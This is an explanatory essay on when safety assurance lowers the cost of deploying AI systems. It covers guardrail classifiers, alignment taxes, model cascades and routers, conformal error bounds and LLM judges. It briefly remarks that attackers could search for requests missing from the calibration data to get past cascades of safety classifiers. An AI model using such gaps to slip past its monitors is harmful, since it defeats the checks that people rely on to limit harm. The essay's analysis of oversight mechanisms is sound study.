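# When safety assurance lowers the cost of deploying AI systems

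## What it means for safety to lower cost

Safety assurance is the evidence and mechanisms that justify confidence that a system stays within an accepted level of risk. For AI systems, it includes tests before release, filters on user requests, software that monitors a model while it runs, and people who review the output. Developers usually budget for these on top of the price of the model. But assurance also changes which models a developer can safely use. If these measures reliably catch a cheap model's mistakes, that model may be able to do a job that would otherwise need an expensive model or a person, and the whole system may cost less at the same level of safety.

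In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered no existing safeguards sufficient for wider access at the time, yet released a public version in June, less than three months later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. Both products cost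 $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and $50 per million output tokens.

Whether the classifiers made the model more expensive depends on the comparison. Fable 5 is a slightly worse product than Mythos 5, because Anthropic has to run the classifiers and some harmless requests get a weaker answer. The two models have the same price, but Anthropic may be spreading the cost of the classifiers over both. Compared with a model that only a few partners can use, however, the classifiers let Anthropic sell to the whole market. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said the release came from "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place". This is the company's own account of its motives, but the sequence of events fits it. The gain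 was also fragile, as Anthropic suspended access to both models three days after the launch because of a US export control directive. By September a successor, Fable 5.1, was on general sale, while Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### The parts of a guarded system

The same few parts recur in systems as different as chatbots, aircraft and driverless taxis. The component does the work, and can be a model, a controller, a set of sensors or a person. A check evaluates a component's output or state before it takes effect, and a monitor is a check that runs during operation. The fallback is the more trusted component, or the person, that takes over when the output fails the check. The escalation rate is the share of cases handed from the cheap component to the fallback.

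In Anthropic's case, Fable 5 is the component, the classifiers are the check and Opus 4.8 is the fallback. The company reports that the classifiers trigger in less than 5% of sessions. This only approximates an escalation rate, because a session can hold many requests. The arrangement is slightly unusual because the fallback is the weaker model. Anthropic lets Opus 4.8 answer a question about viruses because its answer could do less damage.

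More often, the fallback is the stronger and more expensive component. In a cascade, a cheap component handles each case first, and a check passes some cases on to a more expensive one. A router instead picks one model for a request before any model has answered. A guardrail is a check for harmful requests or outputs, as distinct from wrong answers, so Fable's classifiers are guardrails. In run-time assurance, a term from aviation, a trusted monitor hands control from an unproven component to a proven one before the aircraft crosses a safety limit.

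An operational design domain is the set of stated conditions in which a system is designed and approved to work. For a driverless taxi, these might be certain streets, speeds below a set limit, and dry weather. For a language model, they might be certain kinds of input. A developer who narrows the domain needs evidence for fewer situations but gives up the business outside it.

### Alignment taxes, negative taxes and windfalls

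Researchers have mostly discussed the cost of safety as an "alignment tax". Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend. The tax is the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one, in developer time, computing or lost performance. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system if there were no tax. If alignment removed all the performance, the choice would be between an unaligned system and none.

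Recent papers measure only the lost performance. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on a general test suite before safety training minus its score afterwards:

tax = score before − score after

Under this definition, a model that improves has a negative tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses a slightly different definition for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. There, the tax is the drop in reasoning performance, and any improvement counts as zero. Neither definition holds the level of safety fixed, so two models with the same tax may differ greatly in how safe they became. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, defines the tax as the capability lost when training brings a model to a set safety target, which is closer to what a buyer would want to know.

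Some measurements of the tax show a loss of capability, and others show a gain. In Canale's review of earlier work, training on human feedback somewhat reduced the capability of models below about 10 billion parameters but improved the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and more of them generally means a higher running cost.) Results for reasoning models have been worse. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) summarises work from 2025 in which safety training disrupted the models' reasoning, along with several attempts to limit the damage. Developers are more likely to adopt a technique if it is easy to implement and does little harm to capability, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tests adding synthetic text to a model's early training data to improve its alignment.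 The paper's method had only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

In 2024 a group of alignment researchers argued that the field should deliberately look for negative taxes, meaning safety techniques that also make a system more useful. They reasoned that such a technique is better than one that merely costs nothing, because commercial pressure towards more capable AI is so strong that even a company indifferent to safety would have to adopt the technique to keep up. Their main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Every leading developer had adopted it, and tuned models were less toxic and far more useful than the raw ones. The researchers called the idea speculative and their examples early and weak.

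The best-known evidence on RLHF comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. The team then trained a second model to predict the rankings, and optimised GPT-3 against its predictions. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Tuning the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training.

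InstructGPT is good evidence that training for usefulness pays, but it is hardly evidence about assurance, even though people often cite it as safety work that pays for itself many times over. The contractors mostly rewarded usefulness. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training, and gave priority to truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. The tuned models did make up facts about half as often on tasks where the prompt contained all the information needed (21% against 41%). But on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the 1.3-billion-parameter model from the famous comparison did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size. There was also no check on the outputs, and no stated level of risk that the small model had to meet.

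Readers of the 2024 argument raised a related objection. One pointed out that "tax" can mean either how much safety work reduces the usefulness of AI on average, or how much harder it is to build a safe and very powerful AI than a dangerous one. Safety work can make AI more useful on average while safe, very powerful AI remains harder to build, so a useful safety technique does not by itself make safe AI cheaper than unsafe AI. Another reader applied the same reasoning to RLHF, arguing that a model would probably become even more helpful if the people ranking its answers ignored harm, and that this version is the real unsafe competitor. The proponents accepted the first point but replied that such techniques are still worth having because they shift what self-interested companies choose to build. That seems a fair defence, but it gives up the claim that the safe system is the cheapest one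 available.

The related idea of an "alignment windfall" is defined by profit rather than capability. A windfall is an investment that a company expects both to help align future AI and to increase its profits within the next 3 to 12 months. For example, if customers stake their reputations on an AI research assistant's answers, making the assistant more truthful also improves the product. Whether an investment is a windfall depends on the market and the law as well as the technique. A company can also act only on the windfalls it knows about.

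### Three baselines

Much of this disagreement is about what to compare a safeguard against. Whether it saves money depends on which system the developer would have used without it, and there are three candidates.

The unguarded baseline is the same component with no safeguard. A check nearly always adds cost relative to this baseline, because the developer pays for the check on top of everything else. The exception is a check that prevents losses the developer would otherwise have to pay. Research on the alignment tax uses a version of this baseline when it compares a model with itself before safety training.

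The equal-safety baseline is a better, more expensive component that reaches the same level of safety without the check. Comparing against it tests whether assurance substitutes for quality. This comparison is the hardest to make because someone has to show that the two systems are equally safe. The Fable case does not provide it, because Anthropic offered no model that was as capable as Fable 5 and safe to release without classifiers.

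Under the supervised baseline, either people review every output or the developer does not deploy the system. Savings relative to this baseline tend to be large because human time is expensive and an undeployed product earns nothing. They are also easy to exaggerate, because avoiding full review saves nothing if the customer would never have paid for it.

### The cost of one task

A simple equation puts the pieces together. For a system with a cheap component, a check and a fallback, the average cost per task is

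C = c_s + m + e × c_f + r × L + F/N

The developer pays c_s for the cheap component and m for the check on every task. The fallback costs c_f each time it runs, and it runs on a share e of the tasks, which is the escalation rate. The share of tasks on which a harmful error slips through is r, and L is the average loss from one such error. F is the fixed cost of assurance, such as testing, verification and certification, and N is the number of tasks over which the developer spreads it. The alternative is to let the fallback do everything, which costs c_f + r0 × L, where r0 is the fallback's own rate of harmful errors. Subtracting one from the other gives the saving per task:

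saving = (1 − e) × c_f − c_s − m − (r − r0) × L − F/N

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) uses a similar formula. For each request, it adds the cost of running the model to the prices of errors, delay and refusals to answer. Unlike the equation above, it includes delay but not fixed assurance costs. Delay can matter because an escalated task waits for two components in turn.

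Suppose that the fallback costs 10 cents per task, the cheap component 1 cent and the check half a cent, and that 20% of tasks escalate to the fallback. The guarded system then costs 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.5 cents per task to run, which saves 6.5 cents. Suppose also that it lets through one more harmful error per 1,000 tasks than the fallback would, and that each error causes a loss of $50. These losses average 5 cents per task and reduce the saving to 1.5 cents. An assurance programme that costs $1 million would then pay for itself after about 67 million tasks.

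In that second step, the guarded system is less safe than the fallback. The remaining 1.5 cents is a saving only if money can adequately account for the additional harm, which it may for a wrong refund but cannot for a death. If the two systems are equally safe (r = r0), the developer keeps the full 6.5 cents and the programme recovers its cost after about 15 million tasks.

With the same invented figures, the result differs across the three baselines. In the supervised baseline, if a reviewer paid $30 an hour spends one minute on each output, review adds 50 cents per output.

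| Baseline | Running cost per task | Effect of switching to the guarded system (3.5 cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded: the cheap component alone | 1 cent | costs 2.5 cents more |
| Equal-safety: the fallback does every task | 10 cents | saves 6.5 cents |
| Supervised: a person reviews every output | 51 cents | saves 47.5 cents |

The table leaves out fixed costs and differences in errors. With errors included, the guarded system can cost less than even the unguarded baseline if it prevents more than one $50 loss per 2,000 tasks and the developer would have paid for those losses.

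The error term is the most likely to cancel the saving. In the example, 1.3 additional errors per 1,000 tasks would use up all 6.5 cents, and a larger L lowers that limit in proportion. Zellinger and Thomson calculate a loss of about $333 per error in medical diagnosis by multiplying a typical malpractice payout of $500,000 by the estimated chance that a diagnostic error leads to a claim. At $333, one additional error in about 5,000 tasks would use up the saving. This figure covers only what the doctor or the insurer pays. It leaves out harm to patients who never sue, so a system can save its operator money while costing society more. Who bears the loss depends on liability and insurance as much as on the technology.

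Their experiments suggest that the limit is often tight in practice. On the hardest questions of a mathematics benchmark, sending everything to one strong model generally beat a cascade once an error cost more than 10 cents, ignoring delay. The one exception was a cascade that began with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which stayed ahead for error prices up to $10,000. On its own, that model did worse than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but it was much better at judging whether its own answers were right. It also graded all the answers in the study, which may have inflated its results, though Zellinger and Thomson expect the effect to be small. If the result holds, a developer choosing a cheap component should care more about how well the check detects its errors than about how often it makes them.

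The strictness of the check also affects both e and r. A stricter setting raises e by sending more cases to the fallback and lowers r by letting fewer harmful errors through, so a developer has to choose how to balance the two. Anthropic chose a cautious setting for Fable 5 and accepted that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests. These false alarms raise e without lowering r, so a more accurate check can be worth paying for even if m goes up.

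The tenfold price difference between the fallback and the cheap component in the example falls within the range of actual prices. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of ordinary length, Opus 5.5 at $4 and Fable 5.2 at $8, with output prices in the same proportions. Fable therefore costs 80 times as much as Haiku per token but only twice as much as Opus, though models differ in how many tokens they need for a task. An 80-to-1 gap would add less than a cent to the saving in the example, because it would cut the cheap component's cost from 1 cent to about an eighth of a cent but leave escalations at 2 cents and the check at half a cent. With a 2-to-1 gap, the gross saving would shrink to 2.5 cents, which is less than the 5 cents of additional losses.

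The developer may also have limited time to recover the fixed cost. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and Fable 5.1 was on sale by 1 September, twelve weeks later. If a developer had to repeat the $1 million programme for every version at that pace, it would need about 800,000 tasks a day to break even on the 1.5-cent margin. Some of the evidence will usually carry over between versions, which lowers that number. Price cuts can also eliminate the margin. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price one-fifth below Fable 5.1's. If the price of the fallback in the example fell by the same fraction, from 10 cents to 8, the gross saving would fall to 4.9 cents. The additional errors would still cost 5 cents, so the developer would never recover the $1 million.

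## Cheap models backed by stronger ones

A cascade of two language models is the easiest place to measure whether a check pays for itself, because each call has a known price and researchers can count the errors on questions with known answers.

The cheap model answers every question first. The system then computes a confidence score, a number that should be high when the answer is likely to be right, and compares it with a threshold the developer has set. If the score is above the threshold, the answer goes to the user. Otherwise the system discards it and passes the question to the strong model, whose answer goes to the user whatever its score.

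Many models output the probability of each token they write, and the score can be an average of these at no extra cost. A developer can also train a small separate model to recognise wrong answers, or ask the cheap model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. Asking repeatedly can give a better score, but each repeat costs money.

A router, by contrast, chooses a model from the question alone. It calls only one model per question, so it wastes less money on hard ones, but it has to predict how the cheap model will do. A cascade scores the answer the model wrote, so only the cascade checks the output.

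*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) applied the idea to commercial language models when GPT-4 cost 150 times as much per input token as the small model GPT-J. One task was to judge what a financial headline implied about the direction of the gold price. GPT-J answered first, and a small trained model scored the answer between 0 and 1. The system accepted answers that scored above 0.96 and sent the other headlines to a second cheap model, J1-Large, where a score of 0.37 was enough. GPT-4 handled the rest. This cost 80% less than sending every headline to GPT-4 and was 1.5% more accurate. The cascade could be more accurate than GPT-4 alone because, on about 6% of headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a cheap model was right. The largest saving at equal accuracy was 98%. But Chen and colleagues learned the thresholds from labelled headlines and tested them on more of the same kind, so the results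 don't establish a limit on errors on other questions.

### The break-even acceptance rate

Let c1 be the cost of getting and scoring a cheap answer (c_s + m in the earlier equation) and c2 the cost of a strong answer. Every question incurs c1, and only the escalated ones incur c2 as well:

expected cost = c1 + c2 × Pr(escalate)

If the system accepts a share p of the cheap answers, it escalates 1 − p. The cascade is cheaper than the strong model alone when c1 + c2 × (1 − p) < c2, which simplifies to

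p > c1/c2

The saving, as a share of the strong model's cost, is p − c1/c2, where p is the share of cheap answers accepted and c1 and c2 are the costs of the cheap and strong models. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) gives an example with c1 = 1, c2 = 2.7 and p = 80%. The expected cost is 1 + 2.7 × 0.2 = 1.54, which is 43% less than using the strong model alone. The table shows the paper's figures for other cases.

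| Cheap answers accepted | Saving if c2 is 2.7 times c1 | Saving if c2 is 10 times c1 | Saving if c2 is 50 times c1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −7% | 20% | 28% |
| 50% | 13% | 40% | 48% |
| 70% | 33% | 60% | 68% |
| 90% | 53% | 80% | 88% |
| Break-even acceptance rate | 37% | 10% | 2% |

Once the strong model costs ten times as much as the cheap one, a wider price gap adds little to the savings. Going from 10 to 50 times adds 8 percentage points at any acceptance rate, while raising the acceptance rate from 50% to 70% adds 20.

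The formula is easy to misapply because c1 has to include the cost of computing the confidence score. Dou and colleagues measure confidence by running the cheap model 16 times on each question. If a strong call costs 20 times as much as a cheap one, those 16 calls cost 80% as much as a strong call, so the cascade saves money only if it accepts more than 80% of the cheap model's answers. At 90% acceptance it saves 10%, compared with 85% if the score were free.

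The 43% in the example does not reflect this problem because the strong model also answers 16 times, so c2 is the price of 16 strong answers. If each run costs the same, one strong answer costs about 0.17 on that scale, and the cascade costs about nine times as much. Sixteen votes may be more accurate than one answer, but many developers would otherwise buy only one answer.

In *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a three-model version of the method on 300 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They measured cost in calls to the smallest model. The cascade got 85.0% of the questions right at a cost of 34.6 per question. A single call to the largest model got 88.3% right at a cost of 4.76, and a single call to the middle model matched the cascade's 85.0% at a cost of 1.67. They tried only one setting,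 with a loose error target, so a better-tuned version might do somewhat better, but its cost would have to fall about sevenfold to match the largest model's.

### How many models to use

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) compares nine scores, of which five come from token probabilities and four are small statistical models trained on earlier answers. It leaves out scores that need further answers from a model, because they add to the cost a cascade is meant to reduce. The comparison uses eight language models and five benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge, trivia, short factual questions, mathematics and programming.

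For each of 500 budgets, ranging from the average cost of the cheapest model to that of the most accurate one, Bouchard used half the questions to find the best combination of models and thresholds and the other half to test it. Bouchard repeated this process with 50 different splits. Averaged over the budgets, cascades of up to two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best affordable single model, depending on the score and the benchmark.

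Using more than two models rarely helped. Allowing three, four or five did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. Overfitting is part of the reason, since a longer cascade has more thresholds to tune and the search can find settings that work only on the questions used to choose them. But even when Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same questions, so that overfitting could not lower the results, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

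Zellinger and Thomson found that one strong model usually beat a cascade on hard mathematics. This seems to conflict with these gains, but the two studies hold different things fixed. Bouchard fixes the budget, which over most of the range is too small to send every question to the most accurate model. Zellinger and Thomson instead put a price on each error, and even a low price usually made the strong model worth its cost. A developer who has to meet a safety target is closer to the second case, because the target determines the budget. Bouchard's averages do not show how much a cascade would save while matching the best model's accuracy.

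The study also explains why a score can detect wrong answers well and still be of little use. Escalating a question improves the result only if the cheap model is wrong and the strong model is right. Suppose the cheap model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and the strong model would get 15 of those right. One score flags the 15 that the strong model can fix, and another flags the 15 that it cannot. Each score finds half of the cheap model's errors with no false alarms and triggers 15 calls to the strong model, but only the first raises accuracy, from 70% to 85%. A score that mainly tracks how hard a question is for any model behaves like the second. Shared errors also limit other designs that combine imperfect parts.

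Bouchard puts this into a formula using AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For two models, the accuracy gained over escalating the same share of questions at random, averaged over all escalation rates, is

gain = a1(1 − a1)(A1 − 0.5) − a2(1 − a2)(A2 − 0.5)

where a1 and a2 are the accuracies of the cheap and the strong model. A1 is the AUROC of the cheap model's score for whether the cheap model is right, and A2 is the AUROC of that same score for whether the strong model is right. The second term is subtracted because a score that also predicts the strong model's errors sends it questions it will fail. For example, let the cheap model be right 70% of the time and the strong one 85%, with A1 at 0.9. If A2 is 0.68, the average gain is 6.1 percentage points. If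 A2 is 0.89, it falls to 3.4 points, although the score is just as good at spotting the cheap model's mistakes.

In two-model cascades, the seven real scores built to predict correctness had an A1 between 0.63 and 0.80. To test the effect of better scores, Bouchard simulated some with an A1 of 0.9 that reflected only whether the current model was right. A third model then became worthwhile on four of the five benchmarks, adding 0.44 to 1.07 points. When the simulated scores shifted towards reflecting which questions were hard for all the models, with A1 still at 0.9, those gains became losses of 0.04 to 0.15 points. On the mathematics benchmark, the first threshold did worse than random escalation. The advantage of two models over one also shrank but stayed positive. A developer choosing between scores should therefore test how often escalation corrects a wrong answer, which requires running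 both models on a sample of questions.

### From a threshold to a bound on error

A cascade that does well on a benchmark saves money, but it provides assurance only if the developer can state an upper limit on its errors before deployment and give evidence for it. Without such a limit, nobody can say the cascade is as safe as the strong model it replaces.

A confidence threshold does not guarantee a limit on how often accepted answers are wrong. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used GPT-4 to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and accepted its verdict only when its confidence was at least 85%. If its confidence had been accurate, at least 85% of the accepted verdicts would have matched people's choices. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, GPT-4 reached that level in 0.1% of runs.

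Dou and colleagues replace the threshold with a method called conformal prediction. The developer first collects questions with known answers, similar to those the system will face, and runs the cheap model 16 times on each. For each question, the developer records the share of runs that missed the correct answer. If 4 of the 16 runs missed it, the value is 0.25. The developer then sorts these values from smallest to largest. For n questions and a chosen error level α, the cutoff is the value at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 199 questions and α at 10%, that is the 180th value.

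When a new question arrives, the system runs the cheap model 16 times again. For each possible answer, it calculates the share of runs that did not give it, and includes the answer in the prediction set if that share is no higher than the cutoff. If the new question resembles the calibration questions, its correct answer is equally likely to land at any of the 200 places in the ranking. It therefore falls at or below the 180th value, and so is in the prediction set, at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is badly overconfident, because a poor model produces larger sets.

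The cascade accepts an answer when it is the only one left in the set. Suppose the 16 runs give A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. The shares of misses are 0.375 for A, 0.75 for B and about 0.94 for C and D. With a cutoff of 0.5, only A remains and the system returns it. With a cutoff of 0.8, A and B both remain, so the question goes to the strong model, which repeats the procedure with a cutoff of its own. A developer who demands a lower error level gets a higher cutoff, larger sets and more escalations. (The paper's own example links the lower cutoff to a small α, which reverses its formula.)

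The cascade can accept a wrong answer from a model only if that model's prediction set left out the correct one, which happens with probability at most α. Only one model's answer is accepted for each question, so the probability that a cascade of K models accepts a wrong answer is at most K × α. To promise that a two-model cascade will accept wrong answers to at most 5% of questions, the developer sets α to 2.5%.

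The limit could be α instead of K × α if each model were no more likely to err on the questions it accepts than on the rest. Dou and colleagues could not prove that this condition holds, but their tests of small and large models from four families on 18 multiple-choice benchmarks suggest that it nearly does. With α at 10%, the prediction set missed the correct answer more than 12% of the time in seven of the 72 combinations, and the worst rate was 13.8%, well below the K × α limit of 20%.

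A user could still misread the guarantee, because it limits wrong accepted answers as a share of all questions rather than of accepted answers. If the cheap model accepts 30% of questions and the limit α is 10%, up to a third of its accepted answers could be wrong without exceeding the limit.

The guarantee also doesn't cover questions on which even the last model has several answers in its set, where the system returns the most common one. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cascade of Llama models never violated the limit at an α of 5%, 10% or 20%, but it never got more than 35.3% of the questions right in any setting. Its prediction sets always contained the correct answer because they were so large, and the answer the user received was a guess.

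Even for accepted answers, the guarantee is an average, so a system can meet it while failing much more often on one topic or for one group of users. The guarantee also depends on calibration questions that resemble the real ones. Once customers start asking about something new, the ranking argument no longer applies. It would also fail for cascades of safety classifiers if attackers searched for requests missing from the calibration data. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers. It works for multiple-choice questions and short answers, but free text would need an extra step to group answers with the same meaning, which Dou and colleagues leave to future work.

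The cost results are mixed as well. With the error level α at 10%, the share of questions that the cheap model settled ranged from 0% to 99%. It exceeded the 37% break-even rate in 31 of the 72 combinations, mostly on easy reading, science and commonsense questions. In 33 combinations the cheap model settled no questions, so the cascade could not have saved money at any price gap. The Llama cascade on MMLU fell just short of breaking even. It accepted 31% of the cheap model's answers and cost 2.86, against 2.70 for the strong model alone, with accuracy of 75.1% against 74.8%. Dou and colleagues recommend measuring the acceptance rate on the calibration data first and using only the strong model if the rate is below break-even. A stricter error level would send more questions to the strong model.

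### Error budgets for each stage

Sun and colleagues propose a method that needs only one answer from each model, rather than repeated answers. It scores each answer using token probabilities and tests the finished cascade on labelled questions not used to design it.

The developer divides a total error budget among the models. Each model's contribution to the total error is the fraction of all questions on which the cascade accepts a wrong answer from it. If the cascade accepts a model's answers to 10 of 100 questions and two are wrong, the model's error rate on accepted answers is 20%, but its contribution is 2%. The contributions add up exactly to the cascade's total error because the cascade accepts at most one model's answer per question, so the cascade stays within the total budget if every model stays within its share.

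The developer uses one set of labelled questions to find candidate thresholds, a second to choose among the candidates, and a separate set for each model to certify the choice. If the cascade accepts m wrong answers from a model on n certification questions, that model passes when

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ its error budget

Adding 1 to the numerator counts the next question as an error, which makes the guarantee hold for small samples. The developer deploys the cascade only if every model passes.

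Under this formula, a lower error budget requires more labelled questions. Even with no errors, the left side equals 1/(n + 1), so a budget of one error per 1,000 questions requires at least 999 labelled questions, and a budget of one per 100,000 requires at least 99,999. The conformal cascade has the same minimum, because with fewer questions its cutoff would lie beyond the end of the sorted list. Labelling these questions is part of the fixed cost F, some of which recurs with each new model version.

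Sun and colleagues used 318 certification questions for each of the first two models and 384 for the third. They set a total error budget of 45% for their main results. The lowest budgets at which their cascade passed were 30% on GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), 35% on MMLU and 40% on HellaSwag (sentence completion). The cascade made fewer errors than the 45% budget allowed, but it did poorly against a simple alternative. The table shows each option's accuracy and its cost relative to a basic routing system without a guarantee.

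| Benchmark | Certified cascade | Middle model alone | Largest model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3% at 1.29 | 85.0% at 1.10 | 88.3% at 3.14 |
| GSM8K | 75.3% at 1.11 | 86.7% at 1.05 | 91.7% at 3.00 |
| HellaSwag | 65.0% at 1.11 | 69.3% at 1.07 | 75.0% at 3.06 |

The cascade costs about 60% less than the largest model but makes more errors, so it does not meet the equal-safety baseline. The middle model is cheaper and more accurate than the cascade on all three benchmarks, and a developer could certify it with the same kind of test. Each test set had only 300 questions, so the differences on MMLU and HellaSwag could partly be chance, but the 11-point difference on GSM8K is too large for that. The cheap first model was right only 55% of the time on GSM8K, and the cascade accepted too many of its mistakes.

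The certification step is still useful for finding faults. When Sun and colleagues tightened the MMLU budget to 30%, the first model used 1.95 times its share and the second 2.62 times, while the third passed easily. The developer would know which thresholds to raise. The formal guarantee still holds after a failed certification because the system then switches to a fallback policy whose errors the guarantee counts as zero.

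### Judges that can decline

Jung and colleagues obtained a more useful guarantee by letting the system decline to answer. The system predicts which of two texts people would prefer. Developers need many such judgements to evaluate models, and they often use GPT-4 or a similar model because it is cheaper than human judges. The cascade starts with a small model, Mistral 7B, and moves to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 if the previous model isn't confident enough. If GPT-4 isn't confident enough either, the system gives no answer.

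To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues show the model a few examples of one person's choices and ask for a verdict, then repeat this with examples from other people. Confidence is high when the verdicts agree. They use a calibration set of about 500 human judgements to set the confidence thresholds for accepting a verdict. They start with a very strict threshold and lower it step by step, each time calculating an upper estimate of how often the accepted verdicts disagree with people. They stop at the last threshold that keeps this estimate below the target.

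Unlike the conformal cascade's guarantee, this one covers the verdicts the system actually gives, so a low acceptance rate cannot mask a high error rate among them. It also holds for at least 90% of the calibration sets a developer might draw, whereas the conformal guarantee holds on average over all of them. In tests, the system met its target in about 91% of runs. It also met the target more than 90% of the time when the calibration and test texts came from different groups of chatbots, though this is a fairly mild change in conditions.

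On real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of pairs of answers. The cascade guaranteed 80% agreement while judging 79.1% of the pairs, and the two cheaper models decided 88.1% of the pairs it judged. With a target of 85%, it could judge 63.2% of pairs. The unjudged pairs were mostly ones that people also found difficult. When several people judged the same pair, an average of 81.5% chose the more popular answer on the unjudged pairs, compared with 90.2% on the judged pairs.

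The cascade's savings depend heavily on how it measures confidence. With one simulated annotator and a target of 80%, it cost 78.5% less than asking GPT-4 once about every pair. A version that replaced GPT-4 with a weaker model cost 87.4% less, but judged 68.3% of the pairs instead of 77.6%. With five simulated annotators and a target of 85%, the cascade cost 2.85 times as much as asking GPT-4 once. One annotator would have reached the same target at 66% of GPT-4's cost, though slightly more per verdict because 39% of the pairs were left unjudged. The other four annotators raised the share of pairs judged by only about 2 points.

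The cost of a cascade also depends on what happens to the pairs it leaves unjudged. If a developer can drop them, as in a survey of model quality, the main drawback is a possible bias towards easy cases. If every case needs a decision, a person has to judge them. With one million pairs and an assumed price of 50 cents per human judgement, full review costs $500,000. A cascade that settles 77.6% of the pairs leaves 224,000 for people, which costs $112,000 plus the model calls. Human review may cost more than that, because a single reviewer is least reliable on the remaining pairs. The saving over the supervised baseline is still large if 80% agreement is good enough for the pairs the models decide.

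### The router in ChatGPT

OpenAI tried automatic model selection at a much larger scale when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Before the launch, users had to choose a reasoning model from a menu. These models cost more and can take minutes to answer. Fortune (2025) describes a router inside ChatGPT that switched to deeper reasoning when a question needed it. The article also cites William Falcon, head of the AI company Lightning AI, who dates the idea of combining models to around 2018.

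GPT-5's router increased the use of expensive models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said shortly after the launch that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. A router saves money if users would otherwise send everything to the strong model, but hardly any free users had been doing that. Nearly all of them had been using a cheap model, so the router could only raise costs. In exchange, some users got better answers without having to know which model to pick.

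Four months later, OpenAI withdrew the router for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the release note of 11 December 2025, which says the company was "removing automatic model switching for reasoning in ChatGPT" to give users more choice. Gizmodo and The Decoder both point to the expense, and The Decoder also cites a source who said that the slow answers had reduced the number of daily users. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat. If the source is right, the router lost OpenAI daily users as well as adding to its computing bill. A cascade would have been slower still on escalated questions, because the cheap model has to finish before the strong one starts.

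The router had also served a safety purpose by sending messages that showed signs of mental distress to reasoning models, which OpenAI considered better at handling them. Free and Go users lost that protection when OpenAI removed the router for them. OpenAI justified this by saying that the new cheap model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety benchmarks. This is an equal-safety argument in reverse, because if the cheap model is now safe enough alone, the fallback is an unnecessary expense. The argument is reasonable in principle, but it depends on how well the benchmarks represent real conversations with people in distress.

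In 2026 OpenAI left more of the choice to users. With GPT-5.5, it let paying users turn automatic switching on or off. By late October, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, users with access to GPT-6 set the amount of thinking with a slider, and the Business plan had a setting that increased thinking automatically. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 October assign GPT-6 Sol to paying users and GPT-6 Luna, from the company's cheapest line of models, to free and Go users. One automatic switch remains on the $200 Pro plan. When a subscriber uses up the weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance, ChatGPT moves to a less powerful model, regardless of how hard the next question is.

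## Exact checks on the work of unreliable producers

A cascade's confidence score only estimates whether an answer is right, so even a cascade with a statistical bound lets some errors through. For some tasks, a check can determine with certainty whether an answer is right. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes many trial divisions, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is correct. Someone who guesses wrong nearly every time can still be useful, because multiplying each pair reveals every wrong guess.

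An exact check rejects every wrong answer, no matter which model or person produced it. An unreliable producer then adds delay and expense but no danger, so the developer can pick whichever producer makes the whole system cheapest. This works only if checking an answer costs much less than producing one.

### Speculative decoding

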